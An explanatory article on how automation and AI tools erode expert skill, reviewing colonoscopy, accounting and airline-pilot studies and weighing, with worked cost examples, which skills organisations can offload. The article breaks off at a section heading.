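# Deskilling of experts under automation: which skills to offload, how to preserve judgement in unusual cases, and when experts may refuse AI

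## What deskilling means and how automation changes expert work

Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the work. Researchers worried about it as early as 1960, when computers were new to offices, and many of the older examples concern clerks and mill workers. AI systems are now also used for work that takes years of training, such as searching case law, running simulations, drafting clinical notes and proposing scientific hypotheses. Organisations that adopt them usually get faster and often better work, but they need to know whether their experts can still do the job when the system fails and recognise when its output is wrong. They also have to decide which abilities they can do without and when an expert may set the system aside.

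### The basic terms

In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici describe a case of deskilling at a company that relied on a highly automated accounting package until its accountants could no longer carry out one process without it. The company's later switch to a less automated product caused disruption.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year resident, a doctor still in specialist training, whose AI-generated note was flawless in structure and detail but who struggled to explain its reasoning. A resident who has always worked this way has no old skill to recover. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or belief from a tool's errors. The paper cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less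 accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer tracked whether they were right.

Offloading means handing a task, or a step of one, to a tool. Deskilling is one possible result. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Appiah describes a neuroscientist he knows who lets a language model write the boilerplate in grant proposals and would not mind if his grant-writing got worse.

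Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a recruiter might reject a good applicant because of a low software score, without opening the file. The recruiter may still be able to judge the file well, so automation bias can occur without any loss of skill.

Sociologists of work also use "deskilling" in an older sense, which goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that management splits craft work into simple steps, keeps the planning for itself and gives the steps to cheaper workers with less training. A job can lose its skill this way without any worker forgetting anything.

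### Less producing, more checking

A lawyer looking for precedents without AI picks search terms, reads decisions, discards most of them and follows the citations in the rest. Along the way, she learns how courts have treated the issue. With an AI search tool, she starts from a list of decisions with summaries. Her job is now to check each summary against the decision and to look for relevant decisions missing from the list. Finding missing decisions is much harder because nothing on the screen points to them.

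Patent searching, a close relative of legal research, offers some evidence that an AI tool can improve a search overall while the decisive step still depends on expert knowledge. Applicants may deliberately word a patent application so that it looks unlike earlier inventions. In an experiment that Crowston and Bolici review, 221 business students examined five patent claims, each invalid because of an existing patent that used different language. The AI tool produced a tighter set of relevant patents but was unlikely to find the one that invalidated the claim. Students who also received an expert's advice on adding search terms were more likely to find it.

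Simulation software replaces an engineer's long calculations. She enters the geometry, loads and boundary conditions, and reads off the result. To check it, she needs a rough idea of what the answer should be, which engineers used to get from doing the calculations themselves. Appiah recalls that pocket calculators made some engineers uneasy for this reason. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had a similar worry about simulations. When colleagues brought him printouts, he told them that the computer understood the answer but that he did not think they did.

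Much of a discharge summary is paperwork, but writing one also forces the doctor to decide which findings mattered and what should happen next. When an AI system supplies a draft, she can skip that thinking and only check for mistakes, or not read the draft at all. Tsim and colleagues give the example of a first-year resident who regards the summary as work to share with the AI, then submits the draft without scrutiny.

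Technology had changed these professions before generative AI. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) notes that legal research had already moved from libraries to databases and architectural drafting from paper to computers. It argues that generative AI is different because it lets people produce expert-looking work without the apprenticeship that used to come first. Many practitioners end up supervising work they could not do themselves, but they must still vouch for it and answer for what goes wrong.

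### When a worker and a system share a task

Automation affects different jobs in different ways, and Crowston and Bolici offer a model of why. Its four elements are the person, the AI system, the system's output and the task. The person first decides whether to use the system, if her employer gives her the choice. She then gives it an input, which may be her own prompt or something fixed in advance, such as a customer's message. She assesses the output and accepts it, edits it or tries again, then uses the result to complete the task. Her expertise can make a difference at each step, but only if the work is designed to let her use it.

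An automated system may have no effect on how much skill matters. It may also have a levelling effect, where a novice using the system performs about as well as an expert, or a multiplier effect, where experts gain more than novices. Crowston and Bolici expect levelling where the input is preset and the output is easy to judge and needs little editing. They expect expertise to keep its value where the output takes knowledge to assess or repair.

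The studies they review fit this model fairly well. Among 5,179 customer-support agents, an assistant that suggested documents during chats raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14 per cent. Novice and low-skilled agents improved by 34 per cent and experienced ones hardly at all. By contrast, a system that proposed billing codes for patients' records helped all medical coders, but it helped experienced ones more because they could weed out wrong suggestions faster. Under the model, skill at writing prompts could also give experienced workers an advantage, but Crowston and Bolici found no study in which it did.

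Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" to mean that the work left for people requires less skill than the original job, which is nearer to Braverman's sense than to the loss of an ability. A narrow gap between novices and experts while they are using the tool does not show whether the experts' unaided performance has fallen. Crowston and Bolici also leave open whether novices who use such a system learn to do the task independently.

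The model also helps explain why the remaining work gets harder. In a study of credit-card sales, an AI telephone system made the opening calls and screened out people with little interest, then human agents took over. Agents with this help sold more, but the best were 2.8 times as likely to make a sale as the weakest, apparently because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions they hadn't been trained to answer. Crowston and Bolici count this as upskilling, which is probably right for the strong agents.

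They suspect that something similar will happen more widely. AI does best on problems that appear often in its training data, so people may increasingly specialise in the unusual cases that remain. Beginners would then have to learn on those, without the ordinary cases that earlier generations practised on first.

### Where the saved time goes

Science offers some of the best recent figures on the shift from producing work to checking it. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved over two years to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41 per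 cent had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of it checking AI outputs, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter, which is over an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours a week.

Checking differs by field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, but a biologist with a predicted protein function has to make the protein and try it in a living system. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he did not expect this "verification tax" to disappear as models improve. The survey is limited because it drew on online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and because it asked about time and bottlenecks rather than testing what scientists could still do alone.

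Checking an AI system's work can take expert knowledge, as a case from cancer research shows. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, used Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates hypotheses, to look for ways to attack MYC, a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. According to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), she and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting how it had interpreted the question, because it had treated certain protein clusters as the drug when they were the target. Overnight, the system then produced 108 strategies and discarded all but one, an idea her laboratory had never considered. Without the correction, which only someone who knew the biology could have made, all 108 strategies would have addressed a problem that did not exist.

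Office workers report a heavier burden than the scientists do. The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) covers a survey of 6,000 people, who estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they spent more than six checking, correcting and rerunning its output. Because these are self-reported figures and Glean, a workplace-AI company, sponsors the institute behind the survey, the exact ratio deserves little weight. More worrying is that 41 per cent said they sometimes delivered AI-generated work they could not explain, because people who cannot explain a piece of work are poorly placed to check it.

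### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Checking takes skill, and so does stepping in when a system fails. The classic account of how automation undermines both is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a cognitive psychologist's paper on industrial process control. It begins with designers who see the human operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the role. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and for which the designers may have provided little support.

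The operator of an automated system usually still has to check that it works properly and, when it does not, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge pointed to studies of plant operators changing a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made the change smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshot and undershot the target.

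But this skill depends on use. Physical skills deteriorate without practice, especially fine ones such as knowing how far to turn a control and when. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains, it may come at short notice, before the operator has a full picture of what is going on, and usually because something has already gone wrong.

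The irony is that automation takes away the everyday practice that prepared people for emergencies but still leaves the emergencies to them. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be. An operator who rarely intervenes may therefore need more training than one who runs the plant by hand.

Bainbridge's evidence about decay concerned hand control in process plants, and the legal or clinical reasoning of lawyers and doctors might fade more slowly, or differently. But they seem worse off in one respect, because their failures can be harder to notice. A plant that drifts out of range will often set off an alarm, whereas a legal memo that omits the decisive case reads as smoothly as a complete one, so the lawyer has to notice the omission herself before she can take over.

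### If the tool is always there

There is a serious case for accepting some deskilling. Sailors gave up reading the stars for the sextant, and later the sextant for satellite navigation; engineers gave up slide rules. Appiah observes that each time individual skill declined but overall performance improved. He thinks the right comparison, which critics of AI tend to miss, is between people with the tool and people without it, because most modern work is collaborative and specialists already rely on results they could not reproduce. He grants that gastroenterologists in one colonoscopy study found fewer polyps unaided after working with AI, but cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 per cent. If doctors with AI save more lives than they once did alone, a doctor who insists on working alone out of pride is being irresponsible.

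This seems right, and it shows that not every loss of unaided skill is a harm in itself. But it holds only under some conditions, most of which Appiah acknowledges.

Whether losing a skill matters depends partly on whether the technology that replaced it remains available. The accountants' lost skill became a problem only when their company changed software. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation because an enemy might jam GPS. Appiah argues that not everyone needs such reserve skills, since a few competent navigators may be enough for a fleet. That works when those few can be reached at the moment the technology fails.

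Another is the ability to check an AI system's output. Appiah writes that "collaboration presupposes competence", and describes an experiment that supports this. People were good at judging pictures of similar birds, and with an AI system's help they did better than either they or the system did alone. They were poor at judging fake hotel reviews, and there they overruled the system too often and made its results worse. People can just as easily trust a system too much. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz can judge the output of Anthropic's model Claude in his own field but tends simply to accept it in unfamiliar ones. An expert who has lost enough skill has the same problem in their own field.

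A rise in average accuracy can hide a decline on unusual cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert sees 950 routine cases and 50 unusual ones in a year. Alone, she gets 90 per cent of the routine cases and 60 per cent of the unusual ones right, 885 in all. After some years with a tool that is strong on routine work, she and the tool together get 96 per cent of the routine cases right but only 30 per cent of the unusual ones, because the tool fails there and she is out of practice. The total rises to 927 because they make 57 fewer mistakes on routine cases and only 15 more on unusual ones. But if a mistake on an unusual case does more than 3.8 times as much harm as one on a routine case, the organisation was better off before.

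## Whether practising experts lose skill: what the studies found

Few studies have tested whether experts perform worse unaided after working with an automated tool. The main ones concern doctors, accountants and airline pilots. The accountants could no longer do part of their work. The pilots had kept their manual flying skills better than the reasoning that goes with them. The doctors' results received the most publicity but are the hardest to interpret.

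### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the lining of the large bowel with a flexible camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

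In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the software turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still worked without it on some days. The researchers compared those unaided examinations with examinations from the three months before the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to it.

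Before they had the software, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After they began using it, they found one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4 per cent. That is a decline of 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true decline could be considerably smaller or larger.

The patients in the two periods were different people, and detection varied with age. The doctors found adenomas in 36 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 per cent of younger ones. The researchers therefore also calculated an adjusted odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of examinations with one divided by the number without, which gives 226 to 569 (0.40) before the software and 145 to 503 (0.29) after it. The raw ratio of the later odds to the earlier ones is about 0.73. After adjustment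 for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms, and for differences between doctors, the ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so the odds were about 31 per cent lower for comparable patients. Adjustment did not shrink the decline, so the recorded differences between patients do not explain it.

Detection fell at all four centres, and only four doctors improved. The largest fall, 12 percentage points, was at the centre that had started with the highest rate, almost 40 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that some of that fall may be regression to the mean. A centre that has had an unusually good three months will probably look worse in the next three anyway.

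Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a commentary quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. Other specialists were less sure.

### Objections to the Polish study

The most serious objection is that the patients may have changed in ways nobody recorded. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, argues that statistical adjustment probably left some of these differences in place, and that it is unclear from the study whether the trial had randomised all the patients in the later group. Midway through the study, in January 2022, Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

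Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that a heavier workload might have tired doctors or given them less time. This is possible, but the extra patients took slots that screening patients would have filled, so the doctors may not have been much busier overall. The bigger worry is that patients from the waiting list had fewer adenomas to find. This is hard to check because the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination.

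The results of examinations with the software on add to the suspicion. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they had found before they had the software. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same software raised detection by about a fifth, so one would expect a rise. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have got worse and the software only partly made up for it, or the software may help less in ordinary practice than in trials. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried a similar product for three months and found no significant difference, with a detection rate of 40.1 per cent with it and 41.8 per cent without.

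Budzyń and colleagues favour the view that the doctors got worse. In the later period alone, the software appears to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent. They argue that if the doctors in other trials had also grown used to such software, their unaided results would be too low and the trials would exaggerate its benefit. Appiah's case for accepting some deskilling relies on pooled trials of this kind. But as Zhou points out, someone would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had used the software before. Until that is done, a possible bias is not a good reason to disregard results from tens of thousands of patients.

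The study also lacks withdrawal times, as its authors acknowledge. Doctors inspect the bowel as they withdraw the instrument, and they miss more if they hurry. If they hurried on days without the software, detection could have fallen with no loss of skill. The study included only nineteen doctors, and most did too few examinations to compare their individual results reliably. Their overall detection rate without the software was 25.7 per cent, well below the American target of 35 per cent, so the findings may not apply to doctors with higher detection rates.

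Another objection, from Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, is that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly in the study, which they find difficult to reconcile with genuine skill loss. The objection is weak for the number of adenomas. The average fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, which is close to the proportional fall in the detection rate, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, because the average barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did miss more, they seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

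Osmani doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Lack of practice can hardly explain the decline, since these doctors did 648 unaided examinations in the later period, not counting those the researchers excluded. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them, which describes a change in effort and attention more than a loss of ability.

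Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also called *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the findings more favourably. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may put their effort into other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. This remains a conjecture because the study has no data on where the doctors directed their effort.

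Three of the study's authors replied to this and two other letters. They called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials, but did not take up the change in patients or the missing withdrawal times. In June 2026 one of them, Yuichi Mori, was still saying that more studies were needed to confirm the effect, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

### No decline in Japan

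A longer study from a single Japanese centre found no such decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors there from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers then matched patients with similar recorded characteristics (propensity score matching) to obtain two groups of 2,356, one examined with the software and one without.

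The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results depart from an expected rate. A lasting change in performance appears as a bend in the plotted line. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25 per cent before the software arrived improved over time, even in the rooms without it. Doctors who started below 25 per cent showed no significant change in those rooms.

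This is evidence against a general and lasting loss of skill. If three months with the software eroded a doctor's ability, three years should have eroded it further. The Japanese doctors may have learned from the software what subtle growths look like, as the researchers suggest, or they may have improved with experience. But the study covered only one centre, with its own training and standards, and doctors who know researchers are tracking their results may take more care.

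Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also object that doctors in the study found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without the software. They suggest that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. Okumura's group answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. The software would be unlikely to make a doctor overlook growths of that size, so unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely cause.

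The reply is fairly convincing about the cancers, but it concedes that matching may not have made the groups comparable, and that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy differ too much in length, population and method to settle the question. Henry and East's concern also applies to the Polish study, because the adenoma detection rate counts a tiny growth as much as a dangerous one. A doctor's rate can therefore rise or fall without much change in how many cancers she prevents.

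### The accountants who lost their software

The accountants whom Crowston and Bolici mention worked for a Finnish company. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of their case. The researchers went to the company to ask about automation in general, but changed the subject of their study when accountants said they were struggling with work they used to do. They carried out 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them at the company.

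The work was fixed asset accounting, which tracks how much value a firm's buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. Finnish tax rules and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so accountants often have to record two figures and track the gap between them from year to year. If they neglect it, the gap grows and becomes hard to trace. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

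Specialised software took over these calculations in 2008. It produced reports that looked just like the tax office's own form and supplied answers to questions officials might ask. In 2015 managers wanted a single system for the whole company, so they replaced the software with a general package without these functions. The company had used the specialised software for seven years. An earlier report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), says "over a decade", and press coverage has repeated that figure.

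After the change, the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets and found that they no longer knew how to calculate and report some of the depreciation. When the head of the unit asked one of them where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report. They also failed to allocate the differences between the two sets of figures, because the old software had done this automatically and nobody realised that someone now had to do it. Months later, the tax office and clients began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The company had to hire consultants from the old software's maker to trace and correct the errors.

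The software hardly ever failed, so the accountants never needed the skill and did not notice they were losing it. The tax office asked fewer questions than before, and when it did ask one, an accountant could paste in the answer the software had prepared. The software could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. One recalled losing interest during internal training on new tax rules because the software would apply them anyway.

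Managers had no reason to worry either. They had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on. They encouraged the others to take outside training but didn't require it, and they never tested anyone's skills. The accountant responsible for the rules left soon after the decision to drop the software, taking much of the remaining expertise.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle. Software makes difficult work easier immediately, whereas practice does so slowly. As people come to trust the software, they pay less attention to what it does and forget how to do the work themselves. The work then seems even harder without the software, so they rely on it more. Good results also lead managers to stop enforcing the training that would have maintained the skill.

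The evidence is limited because only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and they were describing changes that nobody had measured at the time. According to the 2018 report by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, one of the four had not done this work before the software came, so hers was a case of never-skilling. She was the one who said they had not even known that the software carried out the missing step. But another accountant, who had long experience of the work before the software arrived, also became unsure how to do it.

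### Pilots without the automation

Flight simulators allow better-controlled tests because every pilot can fly the same route and meet the same faults. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew with varying levels of automation, from full autopilot to hand-flying on the basic instruments.

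Only two of the 16 pilots said they practised flying on basic instruments at least sometimes, but most of the 16 handled the aircraft well. While flying towards the airport on basic instruments, they strayed badly from the assigned course on one of 48 opportunities and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five. They had more trouble holding their speed during the busy moment when they had to break off a landing and climb away. The researchers judged that the pilots had retained these skills reasonably well, with some decay that might merit extra practice.

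The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight needs. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and tracks the aircraft's position, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All had learned to do this, but none still practised it. They had more frequent and more serious problems working out where they were and what to do next. In this test, they missed an assigned altitude five times in 32, by nearly 4,700 feet on average, compared with about 730 feet for altitude errors in the hand-flying test. The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced faults, which the pilots had difficulty recognising.

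This contrast fits an older experiment that Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated. Bainbridge worried about both kinds of skill, but the pilots' results suggest that the mental skills deserve more concern. If the same is true elsewhere, lawyers and doctors have more to lose than pilots, because so much of their work is remembering what to check, keeping track of a case and noticing when something is wrong.

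Casner and colleagues also asked each pilot, roughly every two minutes, whether his or her mind was on the flight. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Mind-wandering had no clear link with errors in handling the aircraft, but performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how much pilots' minds wandered when the automation was on. Perhaps pilots who follow and check what the computer is doing, rather than daydreaming, keep practising the reasoning. The study had only 16 pilots, so this is tentative.

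The evidence on hand-flying is less reassuring. In a larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand on basic instruments. Recent practice predicted their precision better than time since flight school or total flying experience. This is a concern for long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month and use automation intensively. In an earlier study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

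These results can be reconciled with Casner's because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as a course indicator moving to the end of its scale, while *Flying the Needles* measured fine control. A pilot who is out of practice may fly less precisely but still stay within safe limits. None of these three studies tested the same pilots before and after years of automation, so they cannot show how much skill any one pilot had lost. But Haslbeck and Hörmann's finding suggests that the skill fades with disuse, because otherwise long experience would have protected the pilots who had it.

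### How to tell lost skill from other causes

People can perform worse without a tool even if they have lost no skill. Their cases may have changed, they may be making less effort, or they may have got used to waiting for the tool's prompts. An organisation needs to know the cause, because retraining will do little for a doctor who knows what to look for but is rushing.

A change in the cases is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least in a simulator. Casner's pilots all flew the same scenarios, and Haslbeck and Hörmann's all flew the same kind of approach, so neither result can be explained by some pilots having harder flights. The colonoscopy studies had to rely on adjustment or matching, which works only for the characteristics that researchers record. Hospitals could get closer to simulator conditions by showing doctors the same recorded examinations with known findings, although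 this would not test how well they handle the instrument.

Effort is harder to judge. If people do as well as ever once they know the result matters, they still have the skill. The accountants had strong reasons to try, since clients were questioning their figures and the company faced penalties, but they still could not do the work. They studied the tax rules, worked backwards from old files to see how the software had done its calculations, and attended training that managers had now made compulsory. Their skills were clearly improving by mid-2017, about two years after the change. Such a slow recovery under pressure is good evidence that the knowledge had gone, or in one case had never been there. The Polish study has no comparable evidence, though withdrawal times would have given a rough idea of the doctors' effort.

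Lost attention is the hardest to separate from lost skill, because knowing where to look is part of being good at finding adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when detection software was on, and a study of breast X-rays in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected computer support. People can slip into such habits quickly, without forgetting anything. In the Polish centres, the software was on one day and off another, so a doctor could easily have carried the habit into a day without it.

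A trial could distinguish these explanations by testing doctors on the same recorded examinations before they start using the software and some months later, and comparing them with colleagues who never use it. It would also need to record withdrawal times and eye movements in real examinations. The researchers could then switch the software off permanently and keep measuring detection. If detection recovered within days, the doctors had probably only changed their habits, but if it took months of practice, they had lost skill.

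## Choosing which skills to offload

An organisation does not always need to restore a skill that its experts are losing. Practice takes time away from patients or clients, and some skills are no longer worth that time once a tool does the work well. Other skills seem just as dispensable but are needed when the tool fails. To tell them apart, managers need to know what each skill is for, which is easier to see in a single step of the work than in a whole job.

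### Splitting the job into steps

A lawyer who writes a research memo frames the question, finds relevant court decisions, reads them and applies them to her client's facts. She might hand the search to an AI system and do the rest herself. Researchers who study automation break jobs down similarly. In *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, Gao and Huang (2026) divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities, such as examining a crime scene for evidence. Four small language models from 2024 then scored each activity from 0 to 3 on whether an AI system could carry it out alone, and from 1 to 5 on how much harm a failure could do. Gao and Huang capped an activity's automation score at 0.3 if a failure could lead to serious litigation. They set the score to zero if a failure could injure or kill someone, however capable the system was.

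AI systems have improved so much since 2024 that the capability scores are out of date. It is still useful to score capability and risk separately, because a system that fails less often can do just as much harm when it fails. But neither scale measures what happens to the people who used to do the activity. Experts can learn to judge the rest of the work by doing a step that is low in risk and easy to automate.

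### Questions to ask about each skill

The first consideration is how often the tool fails or is unavailable. If that never happens, nobody needs the skill as a backup. A vendor's overall accuracy figure is not enough to judge this, because a tool that is wrong in 1 per cent of all cases may be wrong in half of the rare ones. Outages also matter more in some settings than in others, since losing a system for two days a year is a nuisance for an archive but a serious problem for an emergency department.

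The choice should also depend on how much harm an undetected error would do. A clumsy sentence in a report wastes a few minutes, while a missed filing deadline may lose a client the case. The people who answer for errors should help to estimate this harm, and the estimate should include harm to outsiders, which an employer may be tempted to leave out. In Gao and Huang's study, 31 professionals re-scored 100 of the activities. On those where the models had disagreed most, experts in law, ethics and management gave an average risk of 2.86, compared with the models' 2.51. Gao and Huang think the experts were allowing for legal liability. The experts may also have been too cautious, and the study had no data on actual losses to show which explanation is right.

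A skill needs little protection if it fades slowly or if people can relearn it before they need it. Tsim and colleagues consider deskilling in principle easier to correct than never-skilling or mis-skilling, because the organisation only has to bring back the practice. But the Finnish accountants were still rebuilding their knowledge of depreciation about two years after they lost their software. A company could retrain its staff over several months if a supplier gave notice that it was withdrawing a product, but a pilot whose navigation computer fails has to work out her position at once.

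Managers should judge this separately for each step, because a person can be busy all day without practising a particular step, as the Finnish accountants were. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may always delegate the same narrow skill first. The problem has no simple remedy, because people have the most reason to always use whichever system frees the most attention.

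Some skills matter because people use them to check the tool's work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that people who delegate a task may lose the ability to judge it accurately as well as the ability to perform it. How closely the two abilities are linked depends on the task. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, observes that some checks are easy but limited, while others take nearly as much competence as doing the work. For example, a student can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it. But to check a model of an epidemic, she has to know which assumptions are reasonable, which takes almost as much skill as building the model.

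Osano's rule is that students should delegate only as much as they can independently verify. This is a good rule for professionals too, as long as checks by colleagues and reliable tests count as verification.

Other skills may also develop from the one being considered for offloading. Osano draws on theories of learning in which students come to understand a mathematical idea by carrying out procedures, such as learning what a limit is by computing limits. Someone who skipped that work may have little basis for judging a derivation later, so Osano recommends that students do the work themselves before they delegate it. Osano leaves open whether this dependence is unavoidable or results only from how universities have taught mathematics. Until this is known, an organisation can treat experienced and new staff differently. An engineer who has done thousands of hand calculations may be able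 to stop doing them, but a trainee may need to do them to learn how to judge the results.

Finally, an organisation may be able to let a skill lapse if it has a cheaper way to catch the tool's errors. The check has to be independent, meaning it must not fail on the same cases as the tool. For example, a comparison with the bank statement will expose a wrong cash balance however the bookkeeping software arrived at it, but a second AI system trained on similar data may repeat the first one's mistake.

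### A break-even example

An organisation can turn several of these answers into a rough calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool handles 5,000 cases a year and fails on 2 per cent of them, which is 100 cases. Experts who keep in practice miss 10 of these failures, and experts who are out of practice miss 30. If each miss costs $20,000, the 20 extra misses cost $400,000 a year. If practice costs $100,000 a year, it is well worth paying for.

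In general, the yearly cost of the lost skill is the number of cases × the failure rate × the gap between the two miss rates × the cost of a miss. Practice breaks even when it costs the same amount. Here, the break-even failure rate is $100,000 ÷ (5,000 × 0.20 × $20,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Practising may still be worthwhile after the tool's failure rate falls below 0.5 per cent. As the tool improves, experts see fewer failures and have less reason to stay alert, so those out of practice may miss a larger share of them, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation. At a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, the tool fails 20 times a year, and practice is worthwhile if it reduces the share of failures missed by more than 25 percentage points. If experts out of practice now miss 40 per cent of failures instead of 30, while those in practice still miss 10, the reduction is 30 points, which is enough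 to justify practice.

The gap is also the figure an organisation is least likely to know, because measuring it means testing people without the tool. A rough estimate may be enough, because at the original failure rate of 2 per cent, practice is worthwhile whenever the gap exceeds 5 points.

Now suppose the organisation could buy an independent check for $50,000 a year. The check catches 90 of the 100 failures, and the price includes an outside specialist who deals with them.

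| Option | Failures missed per year | Cost of misses | Cost of practice and check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Practice only | 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Check only | 3 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | 1 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $170,000 |

Once the check is in place, practice would prevent only two more misses a year, which is not worth $100,000. On these figures, the organisation should buy the check and let the skill decline. It should decide differently if one of those two misses could kill a patient or bankrupt the firm, because then the average of $20,000 is misleading. The calculation also leaves out any other abilities that develop from the skill.

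### Losses that matter in themselves

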